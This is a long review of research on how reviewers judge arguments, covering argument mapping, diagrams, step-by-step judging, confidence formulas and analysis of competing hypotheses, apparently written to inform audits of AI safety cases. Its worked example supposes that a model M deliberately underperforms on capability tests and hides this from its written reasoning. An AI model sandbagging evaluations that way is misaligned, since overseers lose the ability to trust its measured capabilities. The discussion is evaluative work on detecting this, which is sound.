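Teaching the same course with and without maps is a better test of what the maps contribute. Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had done this in a large randomised trial, though there had been a small one. In *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, a doctoral thesis at the National University of Ireland, Galway, Dwyer (2011) randomly assigned 101 psychology students to one of two versions of a six-week course. One version used maps, and the other used hierarchical outlines, which are indented lists that show the same reasons and objections as text. The recorded lectures had identical narration, and each of the two classroom facilitators ran a group of each kind. Another 33 students who had wanted to take the course but had timetable clashes served as controls.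 Of the 134 who started, 81 finished.

These are the average scores on the California test, in per cent.

| | Start | End | Evaluation questions, start | Evaluation questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 48 | 51 | 46 | 45 |
| Outlines | 44 | 50 | 41 | 41 |
| No course | 41 | 43 | 36 | 34 |

Dwyer used different forms of the test at the start and the end, and they may not be equally hard, so only the differences between groups mean much. After adjusting for starting scores, Dwyer found no significant difference in overall score among the three groups, and maps did not beat outlines on any skill tested.

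The evaluation questions come closest to what a reviewer does. Neither course by itself had a significant effect on evaluation scores, although the two taught groups combined scored higher than the controls (p = 0.04). Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart's published account of the same trial, *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), reports that the mapping group alone scored higher than the controls on evaluation, a result that does not appear in the thesis. In both accounts, maps and outlines did equally well.

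The trial was too small to show whether maps work better than outlines. With about 27 students in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect was around 0.75. An advantage of 0.3 for maps would be well worth having, but could easily have gone undetected. The controls are also a weak comparison, because Dwyer did not assign them at random and they had less reason to try hard on the tests.

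Dwyer gave students little feedback because it would have been difficult to keep it equal across groups. This may have made mapping less effective, since van Gelder considers good feedback essential. But feedback may also account for some of the benefit in other courses. Dwyer describes a study by Butchart and colleagues (2009) in which students who did mapping exercises on a computer gained 0.45 if the program told them whether their answers were right, and 0.22 if it didn't. Butchart and colleagues did not test whether that gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, about half the gain depended on feedback, which a teacher could add to any kind of exercise.

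Dwyer later taught an online argument mapping course whose students did outscore controls on overall critical thinking. The controls took no course, so here too the gain could have come from the teaching rather than the maps.

### A demanding seminar at Princeton

The strongest result on a good test comes from Cullen and colleagues, who taught argument mapping to 105 first-year students at Princeton between 2013 and 2017, in seminars of 15. For 12 weeks the students mapped arguments from real philosophy papers. A typical class lasted three hours, with three instructors walking round to help, and students spent another five and a half hours a week on problem sets. They got comments on drafts of their maps, revised them, and got more comments on the finished versions.

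Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random, so they compared the seminar students with 56 other first-year students, recruited mainly from those who had wanted a place in the seminar but not got one. Both groups took LSAT logical reasoning tests at the start and end of the semester. On average, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly on the second test, and the comparison group answered 0.5 more. They reported an effect size of 0.71, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

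The figure of 0.71 is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of students' gains, which was about 2.9 questions. Dividing by the standard deviation of their starting scores, 4.1 questions, gives about 0.5. The seminar students also started a little lower and so had more room to improve. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or about 0.37 when divided by 4.1. This is only slightly above the 0.30 that critical-thinking teaching achieves on average, and the seminar took more than eight hours of work a week. Still, earlier mapping courses had hardly changed LSAT scores.

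Seminar students also wrote better essays. A grader who did not know which course each student had taken scored 15 seminar essays and 44 essays from a large philosophy lecture course, all on the same readings and topics. The seminar essays averaged 7.5 for understanding of the arguments, compared with 5.8 for the lecture essays.

Motivation is less likely to explain the improvement here than in most of these studies, because many of the controls had wanted to take the seminar. Practice and feedback are still very likely explanations, because the controls had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues say their design cannot show how much of the improvement is due to visualisation.

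A reviewer who spent a semester analyzing arguments, with an expert correcting the work, would probably reason somewhat better afterwards. I know of no good evidence that the exercises have to use argument maps.

### Reading a map instead of prose

Reviewers rarely get a semester of training before they are given a document to review, so the question is whether a map of the argument would help them more than prose. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory and comprehension performance* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three randomised experiments that bear on this question, all with students who had heard one lecture on the subject.

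In the first experiment, 131 students had ten minutes to study an argument of 30 statements about whether computers can think. Some read it as prose and others as a map, either in a lecture hall or alone in a booth. They then took a test without the material. In the second experiment, 286 students studied an argument of 30 or 50 statements about whether aggression has biological causes. They took a memory test straight afterwards, and 199 of them took it again a week later.

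| Average score | Prose | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, recall out of 28, lecture hall | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Computers, recall out of 28, booth | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Computers, comprehension out of 12, lecture hall | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Computers, comprehension out of 12, booth | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Aggression, 30 statements, recall out of 24, same day | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Aggression, 30 statements, recall out of 24, a week later | 6.3 | 7.6 |
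| Aggression, 50 statements, recall out of 24, same day | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Aggression, 50 statements, recall out of 24, a week later | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Maps clearly helped students remember the argument on the same day, but a week later the difference was no longer significant. The same-day advantage also looks smaller for the longer argument (1.2 points) than for the shorter one (3.1 points), although that contrast could be due to chance. Dwyer and colleagues had expected the opposite, since maps are supposed to help most when there is a lot to keep track of. If the pattern is real, maps may help less with safety cases, which can run to hundreds of statements.

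The comprehension scores are more surprising. Students had to say whether each of 12 statements from the argument supported or opposed the idea that computers can think. Map readers scored no better than prose readers, even though a map uses coloured boxes and words like "because" and "but" to show how each statement bears on the one above it. Both groups scored close to six, which is what they would get by guessing.

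Maps could still help a reviewer. The students answered from memory, whereas a reviewer keeps the document open and can look up which box supports which. The students also knew that a test was coming, and may have memorised statements instead of thinking about them. But the map readers remembered more of the argument without understanding it any better, so memory is not a reliable sign of understanding.

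In the third experiment, which tested making maps, Dwyer and colleagues gave 136 students a text on the right to bear arms and asked them to fill the gaps in a map, fill the gaps in an outline, or write a summary. The map group then scored an average of 9.4 out of 24 for recall, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. Both structured formats beat the summary. The researchers found no significant difference between maps and outlines, but the result doesn't rule out a modest advantage for maps.

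None of these students had to judge whether the argument was good. An experiment by Cullen and Sharma came closer to testing judgement by measuring whether readers changed their minds. Readers became more supportive of a border wall after reading a map than after reading prose, with an effect size of about 0.4 that only just reached significance. To check that readers were not just impressed by how the diagram looked, Cullen and Sharma also tested a jumbled map, with the same claims in boxes that no longer formed an argument. Readers of the jumbled map responded like readers of the prose.

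So the readers were reacting to the structure of the argument, which is encouraging. But being easier to persuade makes someone a better reviewer only if the argument is sound. The natural follow-up would be to map a bad argument clearly and test whether readers resist it. If a clear map made both good and bad arguments more convincing, a company could use one to get a weak safety case accepted.

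Diagrams may also help less with realistic content than with abstract problems. In a dissertation at Columbia University, Mason gave people causal models, which show what causes what, as text or as diagrams. People given diagrams did better than people given text on most tasks when the variables were abstract, but no better when the variables had a real-world context. Safety arguments are full of realistic content, so readers may reason from what they already believe about the subject and pay less attention to the arrows.

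### Diagrams in software engineering

Software engineers have run similar experiments on technical documents, in which readers could consult the document while answering questions. Scanniello, Staron and colleagues (2014), in *On the Effect of Using SysML Requirement Diagrams to Comprehend Requirements*, tested 87 students in Italy and Sweden. Each student read the requirements for a car's control software and a security system, one with requirement diagrams and one without, and answered nine multiple-choice questions about each. An answer counted as correct only if the student chose all the right options and no wrong ones.

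Students in Italy got 66 per cent of the questions right with the diagrams and 45 per cent without them. Students in Sweden got 51 per cent right with the diagrams and 39 per cent without. The students took no longer with the diagrams, even though they had more to look at. They also felt slightly surer of their answers, and this time their higher scores justified the added confidence.

These are large gains, but every student had the full written list of requirements, and some had diagrams as well. Part of the benefit may come from seeing the information twice, or from having someone else work out how the requirements relate to each other. For an auditor, the practical lesson is that a diagram works well as an addition to a written report. The experiment did not test whether a diagram could replace the report. Scanniello and colleagues also point out that real specifications can be over 300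 pages long, far longer than theirs.

Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2018) made a closer comparison in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models Based on Sequence Diagrams*. Their participants read diagrams of possible attacks on a system, with the risks marked either by graphical symbols or in words. The two groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with symbols spent 23 per cent less time on each task. A reviewer could use the time saved to look for flaws, or could just finish earlier.

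*An Experimental Scrutiny of Visual Design Modelling* (Amálio, Briand and Kelsen, 2020) reports the engineering experiment closest to reviewing. It studied the Visual Contract Language, which uses pictures for rules that software designers normally write as text. The 43 participants did several tasks, including finding defects in a design, with this language and with a standard combination of diagrams and written rules. The results favoured the visual language for both finding defects and understanding a given design.

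This is evidence that a change of notation can help people find faults in someone else's work, but it may not carry over to safety arguments. The written rules in this experiment were in a formal language that looks like program code and is harder to read than plain English, so pictures may have less of an advantage over ordinary prose. Defects in a software design also differ from weak inferences. A reader can often find a defect by comparing the design with a description of what the software should do, but there is no such description for checking whether low test scores are good evidence that M lacks an ability.

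### Structured text without diagrams

If the benefit comes from making the structure explicit, boxes and arrows may be unnecessary. In *Safety Case Notations: Alternatives for the Non-Graphically Inclined?* (2008), the NASA researcher C. Michael Holloway suggested that some people find text easier to use than the popular graphical notations. The paper sketches five text-based ways to write a safety case, including an outline and a format modelled on a mathematical proof.

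In a proof-like format, every line has to state what it rests on. Part of the argument about M might look like this.

1. The 40 tasks call for every skill that a break-in requires. (Evidence: the table matching tasks to skills.)
2. M completed three of the 40 tasks. (Evidence: the test logs.)
3. Low test scores show that a model lacks the ability. (Evidence: none given.)
4. Therefore M lacks the ability to break into a network without human help. (From lines 1, 2 and 3.)

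The weak step is at least as visible here as in the tree of claims, and perhaps more so, because the format requires a justification for every line and the author has none for line 3. A diagram can impose the same rule, though GSN doesn't.

Dwyer's results fit this view fairly well. Outlines worked about as well as maps for teaching critical thinking and for helping students remember an argument they had worked through themselves. In another experiment in Dwyer's thesis, black-and-white maps helped memory as much as colour ones. Dwyer concluded that the hierarchy may matter more than the spatial layout.

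Diagrams should have an advantage when related statements are pages apart in the text, at least if the diagram fits on one page, which the longer of Greenwell's two air traffic diagrams did not. None of these studies compared a long diagram with a long outline.

Holloway's proposal suggests that it would be fairer to compare diagrams with numbered text that spells out the same steps than with ordinary prose. But it offered preliminary ideas and no experiment, so it can't show that text works as well as diagrams for reviewers.

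### How much of this is about finding flaws?

Very little of this research measures whether people can find flaws in someone else's argument. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. Fifteen used achievement tests, nine looked at the maps that students produced, seven graded essays and the other 14 used a mixture of measures. The review has no category for flaw detection, though some of the tests include questions about it.

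The studies also tend to be small and loosely controlled. Twenty-six of the 45 had fewer than 50 participants, and the review classes 34 as quasi-experiments. It has no separate category for randomised experiments, although it includes those by Dwyer and colleagues. Only 11 studies taught students how arguments work, while 18 just showed them how to use the software. The review calls for large randomised trials, as van Gelder had ten years earlier. Its search was run in February 2024, so it does not cover newer trials.

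Wider research on teaching people to argue has a similar emphasis. Ricco (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning*, counts criticising an opponent's reasoning as one of the skills involved, but reports benefits such as deeper learning of school subjects and better writing.

The LSAT is probably the best of the tests used so far, because some of its logical reasoning questions ask what is wrong with a short argument. But Cullen and colleagues report only a total score, which mixes these questions with others. Students answering these questions also know that the argument has a flaw and choose from five possible answers, while a reviewer of a safety case gets no such hints. Because every argument in these questions is flawed, they also can't measure false alarms.

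At the time of their 2018 paper, Cullen and colleagues were running laboratory experiments to separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of the teaching. Some participants learned from diagrams and others from prose examples. They all then read short arguments, each with either a diagram or a matching description in words, and answered questions about the arguments' structure. Much the same design could test reviewers if the arguments were longer and contained deliberately planted flaws.

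## Does judging an argument one step at a time help?

Maps and outlines change what a reviewer reads, but a review can also change the reviewer's task by giving each step in a tree of claims to a different person, who judges only whether that step holds. Under the weakest-link rule, the whole argument fails if any step fails. This rule suits arguments in which every step is necessary.

For the argument about model M, one reviewer would be asked how likely it is that M lacks the ability to break into a network, assuming that the 40 tasks require every skill needed for a break-in and that M completed three of them. The reviewer would find it hard to answer without thinking about the weak step, even if the author never wrote it down. A long safety case could also be divided among many people, none of whom would need to understand all of it.

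Reviewers who judge one step at a time may miss a flaw that lies between steps. For example, the meaning of "ability" shifts partway through the argument about M. A reviewer who sees only the top step will probably read the word broadly and accept the step, while one who sees only the scores may read it narrowly and accept that step too, so both steps pass even though the argument is bad.

### A test with film reviews

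The main experiment on this procedure is reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by William Saunders and colleagues at the research nonprofit Ought. They tested whether people who each see a small part of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. They used film reviews by Roger Ebert because an expert can settle most claims about a one-page review by reading it.

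For each review, an expert wrote a claim that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotes meant to undermine each step. Every claim came in three versions:

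- depth 0, the claim alone
- depth 1, the claim with supporting quotes and rebuttal quotes, which makes a single step
- depth 2, the claim supported by subclaims, each with its own quotes, and rebuttals throughout, which makes about four steps on average

Judges saw one step and gave the probability that its claim was true. At least four people judged each step. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments across 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones.

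To turn these probabilities into a verdict, the researchers had to decide which judgment to use when judges disagreed, and how high it had to be for the step to pass. They made both choices after seeing the data. These are the results for depth 2 under four settings. (The counts in the lower three rows follow from the rates that Ought published.)

| Judgment used for each step | Needed to pass | Accuracy | False claims rejected (of 25) | True claims rejected (of 24) |
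|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the lowest | 23% | 0.69 | 24 | 14 |
| Roughly the lowest | 29% | 0.67 | 24 | 15 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.59 | 17 | 12 |
| Median | 75% | 0.55 | 21 | 18 |

Rejecting every claim unread would score 0.51. The best setting scored higher, but each depth-2 tree collected about 32 judgments, and a single pessimistic one was enough to reject the claim. As a result, it rejected nearly all the false claims and more than half of the true ones.

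d′, the measure used earlier to score reviewers, is about 1.5 under the best setting and 0.3 under the worst. Some of that gap could be real, since the most pessimistic judge may have noticed something that the median judge missed. But some of it is probably luck, because there were only 49 claims and the settings were picked afterwards.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average rating for most steps was above 50 per cent even when the claim was false. Still, their ratings helped somewhat to distinguish false claims from true ones. Nine of the false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile rating was below 25 per cent, compared with only one of the true claims.

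### Evidence or finer structure?

At depth 0, the judges were guessing. Their median rating was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. They did better at depths 1 and 2, but those depths included evidence and depth 0 did not. Most people would judge a claim about a review better after reading quotes from it, whatever the format.

The more useful comparison is between depths 1 and 2. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so its judges saw the whole argument, while each depth-2 judge saw only part of it. With the best settings for each, the verdict was right for 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Ought says the results don't show a difference, even though the experts were told to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees and some depth-2 judges had more text to go on. So the experiment gives no reason to think that splitting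 the argument into more steps helped.

It doesn't rule out a benefit for longer arguments either. Anyone can hold a few film quotes in mind at once, and splitting might start to pay only when an argument is too big for that. A direct test would give one group whole depth-2 trees and another group the same trees in pieces. Ought didn't include the first group. (The related idea of debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, usually lets the judge see the entire exchange.)

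### What the judges overlooked

The researchers also examined the judges' mistakes in the 25th-percentile setting. They list nine false claims that the judges accepted, one more than the published rates imply. In eight of the nine, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges found this convincing, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert writing the rebuttal could only quote the review, so they couldn't directly point out the gap in the argument.

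The step-by-step procedure did little to expose omissions, which diagrams don't expose well either. Eight of the nine trees also had overly complicated steps, even though the point of splitting an argument is to make each step simple.

Splitting an argument into steps can also remove context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review makes clear that they are older, but the clues are too spread out to fit in a short rebuttal. True claims could be hard to support for a similar reason, because a critic can spend two paragraphs showing that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 wrongful rejections. Evidence about AI models can be just as scattered, for instance if an evaluator's suspicion rests on small oddities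 across hundreds of transcripts.

Ought suggested, but had not tried, letting the second expert write objections in ordinary words, training the judges better, and using larger trees with simpler steps.

### Later experiments

Few later tests have used human judges, and the closest one varied how the reasoning was displayed more than how people judged it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats, said whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it wasn't.

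| Format | Correct verdict | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text shown step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, higher than any group's average. The verdicts therefore don't show whether students judged well or were just suspicious. The last column is better evidence, because calling every solution wrong doesn't help a student find the faulty step. On that measure, all three structured formats had better results than ordinary text.

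The cause of the improvement is less clear. The structured formats also included a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and a second panel that kept the question in view. The code-like format, which did not show one step at a time, performed about as well as the text format that did. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy among the three structured formats, and none among all four formats for any single type of error, including missing steps. Each student saw only one example of each type, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

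These students could also move back and forth through the whole solution, unlike the judges in Ought's experiment. A reader can check a step in school arithmetic by doing the calculation, which is rarely possible in a safety argument.

Researchers have more recently tested step-by-step judging with AI judges, though the results may not apply to people. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four AI judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, which was meant to stop them from picking a side when the evidence conflicted. This corrected at most about half of such mistakes. In one count it removed 17 unjustified verdicts but added 11 false reports of conflict, so the judges had become more reluctant to pick a side but no better at telling when the evidence conflicted. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), on automated fact-checking,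 reports that splitting a claim into parts helps when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. When those verdicts are unreliable, splitting can make no difference or do harm.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose five reviewers each judge one step of an argument, and each is 90 per cent sure that the step holds. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the chance that the whole argument holds is

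$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

The weakest-link rule doesn't register this. If a step needs 50 per cent to pass, five steps at 90 per cent all pass. So do five steps at 60 per cent, although the chance that all of those hold is only about 8 per cent. (A low figure doesn't mean that the conclusion is false. M might be safe for reasons that the argument never mentions.)

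The same calculation applies to the reviewers' own mistakes. If they wrongly fail one sound step in ten, a sound argument with five steps passes 59 per cent of the time, and one with 50 steps passes about once in 200 tries. For a long safety case, reviewers would have to recheck a failed step rather than reject the argument, or almost nothing would pass.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this arithmetic to a published template for arguing that a model cannot enable serious cyberattacks. They examined one small part, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more. Including the conditions attached to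 each step, a reviewer has seven probabilities to estimate. To be 95 per cent sure of the seven-day claim, the reviewer would need to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each of the seven. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such confidence, and the rest of the safety case would require even more.

But multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent, and steps in a safety case often share a source. If the five steps at 90 per cent all rest on the same test logs and would all hold or all fail together, the chance that all hold is 90 per cent. If no two would ever fail together, their 10 per cent chances of failure add up to 50 per cent, which leaves a 50 per cent chance that all hold. So without knowing how the steps are related, a reviewer can say only that the chance is between 50 and 90 per cent.

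An error that all the reviewers share and none has noticed is worse. Suppose five reviewers each judge one step and are 99 per cent sure of it, which gives 95 per cent for the whole argument, but all assume that M was trying its best in the tests. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it wasn't, and the argument is worthless in that case, the true figure is about 86 per cent. Adding five more reviewers who make the same assumption would not correct this.

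Omitting a step can cause an even larger error. Suppose reviewers of the argument about M rate only its two factual claims, giving 95 per cent to the claim that the tasks cover every skill and 99 per cent to the claim that M completed three of them. The product is 94 per cent. If the unstated step from low scores to inability deserves 50 per cent, the product should be 47 per cent, but nothing in the reviewers' calculation shows that a step is missing.

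### Formulas for confidence

Engineers have proposed more elaborate ways to combine ratings of individual steps. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some probabilities depend on others. Six use theories that track belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, and one takes a weighted average. Where possible, they reproduced the inventors' own example, changed the inputs and checked whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for building a test.

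In one test, Graydon and Holloway used an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. The technique gave the main claim a score of 0.80 for how well the evidence supported it. They then changed the evidence on one hazard so that it strongly indicated danger. The score dropped only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable, because the 20 good results outweighed the alarming one. Next they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence were unchanged, but the score fell to 0.08 and the argument became unacceptable. The weakest-link rule would have rejected both versions.

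Another technique handled omissions poorly. In its example, a system is considered safe because two listed hazards have been eliminated, which is a good reason only if the list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent.

The inventors had little evidence that their methods worked. In the only experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When the students rated the same step again, their ratings typically changed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The technique's ratings differed from the students' by about as much. This is weak evidence for the technique, because the experimenters had tuned it using the same students' ratings and could not tell whether those ratings were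 right.

In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance* (2017), the computer scientist John Rushby argued that the methods fail because they treat a safety case as a heap of evidence and are "blind to the logical content of the argument". As in his earlier paper, *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), he proposed judging the two kinds of step differently. A reviewer weighs the evidence for each bottom-level claim and accepts the claim if the evidence is strong enough. Every higher-level claim must follow logically from the claims beneath it. If it doesn't, the safety case's author must add the missing assumption and find evidence for it.

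Rushby also gives a reason not to put a number on a gap in the reasoning. Anyone who knew the missing assumption would be irresponsible not to add it to the argument, and nobody can estimate how doubtful an unknown assumption is.

This deals with the example of the 21 hazards, because the claim about the refuted hazard is false and the argument fails before anyone calculates anything. But Rushby didn't reject numbers altogether, and for a while he and Robin Bloomfield recommended multiplying confidences or adding up doubts. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they no longer advise either for general use, because the results are always very low and barely depend on the shape of the argument. They now choose a formula according to how the supporting claims are related, so three claims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence can give very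 different levels of overall confidence.

| How the three claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and their failures may never overlap | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | 90% |
| They are independent grounds for the same claim | 99.7% |

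The choice of row matters more here than any plausible disagreement over the three ratings. A reviewer who sees only one step can't make that choice, because they need to see the whole argument to tell whether the claims are separate requirements or several supports for one conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the new method escapes the NASA counterexamples. In the one with an incomplete list of hazards, the method multiplies by confidence in the list, so near-total distrust of the list gives near-zero confidence in safety. They concede that the new formulas, like most others, can still let many strong claims hide one weak one. They therefore say that reviewers must first check the logic and search for objections, and calculate confidence only if the argument survives. The numbers may then help reviewers compare two sound arguments or decide where more testing is worth the money. They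 can occasionally help reviewers notice a claim that everyone had accepted too easily, but reviewers have to catch most of the flaws beforehand, without the formula.

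## Does analysis of competing hypotheses reduce confirmation bias?

Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to search for objections before they calculate anything, but confirmation bias can make people poor at finding reasons to doubt an answer they already favour. Many intelligence agencies teach their staff to counter this bias with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure in which an analyst scores each piece of evidence against several rival explanations in a table.

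Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It spread after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, report that a 2004 US law made structured techniques mandatory in intelligence work, and that a 2009 government handbook calls ACH "highly effective" without citing any evidence. Researchers have since tested ACH in several randomised experiments, some with working analysts, which is more testing than most review procedures have had.

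### Eight steps

In the book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer complains that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does, without noticing that the same evidence would fit other answers too. He proposes an eight-step alternative.

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
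2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along one row at a time, marking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and take out evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
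5. Work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if a few key items were wrong, misleading or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the winner.
8. Say which future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer considers the third step perhaps the most important. He calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, for example, but it hardly helps to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause it.

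Model M may have scored low on the break-in tasks because it lacks the ability, because it underperformed on purpose, or because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Suppose the developer also reports that better prompts and extra tools hardly changed the score, and that M's written reasoning contains no plan to score low. In the table, C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

| Evidence | M lacks the ability | M underperforms on purpose | Testers drew out too little |
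|---|---|---|---|
| M completed three of 40 tasks | C | C | C |
| Better prompts and tools hardly changed the score | C | C | I |
| M's written reasoning contains no plan to score low | C | I | C |

The low score fits all three explanations, so it can't decide between them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the same answer:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

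The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. If a low score is 95 per cent likely under each explanation, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An auditor who thought beforehand that M was twice as likely to lack the ability as to be hiding it should still think so after seeing the score. The score seems informative because it counts against a fourth possibility, that M has the ability and shows it freely.

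With all three rows filled in, lack of ability has no inconsistencies and each rival has one. But its lead over deliberate underperformance depends entirely on the third row, which is weak evidence. Heuer distinguishes disproved hypotheses from unproven ones, and deception is often only unproven because a competent deceiver leaves few traces. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer says analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see signs of a test that India was trying to hide. An auditor can likewise ask whether M's written reasoning would show signs of underperformance that M was trying to hide. M's record on similar tasks in ordinary use would be more helpful, since success there would be strong evidence that M has the ability.

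### What goes wrong when analysts count

Heuer's fifth step has become a scoring rule. In the version Mandel and colleagues describe, analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), add up only the negative ratings, and prefer the hypothesis with the smallest total against it. A simpler version just counts the inconsistent items.

Either version can pick the wrong hypothesis. Suppose H1 is that M lacks the ability, and H2 is that M underperforms on purpose. M fails two tasks that are easier than some it passed, and each failure is 0.8 times as likely under H1 as under H2. The testers then train M directly on the tasks, and its score still doesn't rise. Suppose this result is 0.05 times as likely under H2 as under H1.

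Two items count against H1 and one against H2, so the simple count favours H2. With equal odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} = 1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times \frac{1}{0.05} = 12.8$$

H1 is therefore about 93 per cent likely, assuming the three results are independent under each hypothesis. Scoring from −2 to +2 helps a little, because the strong item then scores −2, which makes the two hypotheses tie. But one more failed easy task would put H2 ahead again on this scale, although the odds would still favour H1 by about 10 to 1.

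Ratings also depend on how readily an analyst uses the bottom of the scale. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who reach different conclusions even though they agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count rather more strongly against B. All three analysts give A a total of −5. The first rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, so prefers A. The second gives one of those items −1 instead and gets a tie. The third gives all three −1 and prefers B. (The paper mistakenly swaps the first and last verdicts.)

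The rule ignores supporting evidence because, as Heuer points out, anyone can list many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. But when there are only two hypotheses, evidence against one is evidence for the other, and the likelihood ratio already accounts for facts that fit both. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that theories can be refuted but never proven. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but few single facts could refute the claim that a country is developing a nuclear weapon, or that M lacks an ability.

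Heuer qualifies the rule in his own chapter. He calls the count of minuses a rough ranking and insists that the analyst make the decision rather than defer to the table. He also suggests that analysts could write in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying those probabilities down each column would give Bayes' rule, except for the starting odds, which ACH has no step for.

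### The first experiments

ACH can reduce confirmation bias only if analysts show it, and most laboratory demonstrations of the bias use short puzzles with fewer than ten pieces of information. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found only one earlier study of a realistic analysis, by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner in 1989. In that study, pairs of US Army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would take, then received 45 reports in three batches. The reports supported the two most likely routes equally, yet the analysts' confidence in their first choice was generally high and tended to rise. They usually recognised when evidence contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight than evidence that supported it.

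Folker's *Intelligence analysis in theater joint intelligence centers* (2000) reported the first experiment on ACH itself. It compared how analysts who used the method and analysts who worked less formally did on two problems. According to Cheikes and colleagues, ACH helped analysts find the right answer to only one of the problems, and both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) summarises the same work as finding a significant advantage for ACH, which is rather generous given that the method helped on only one problem.

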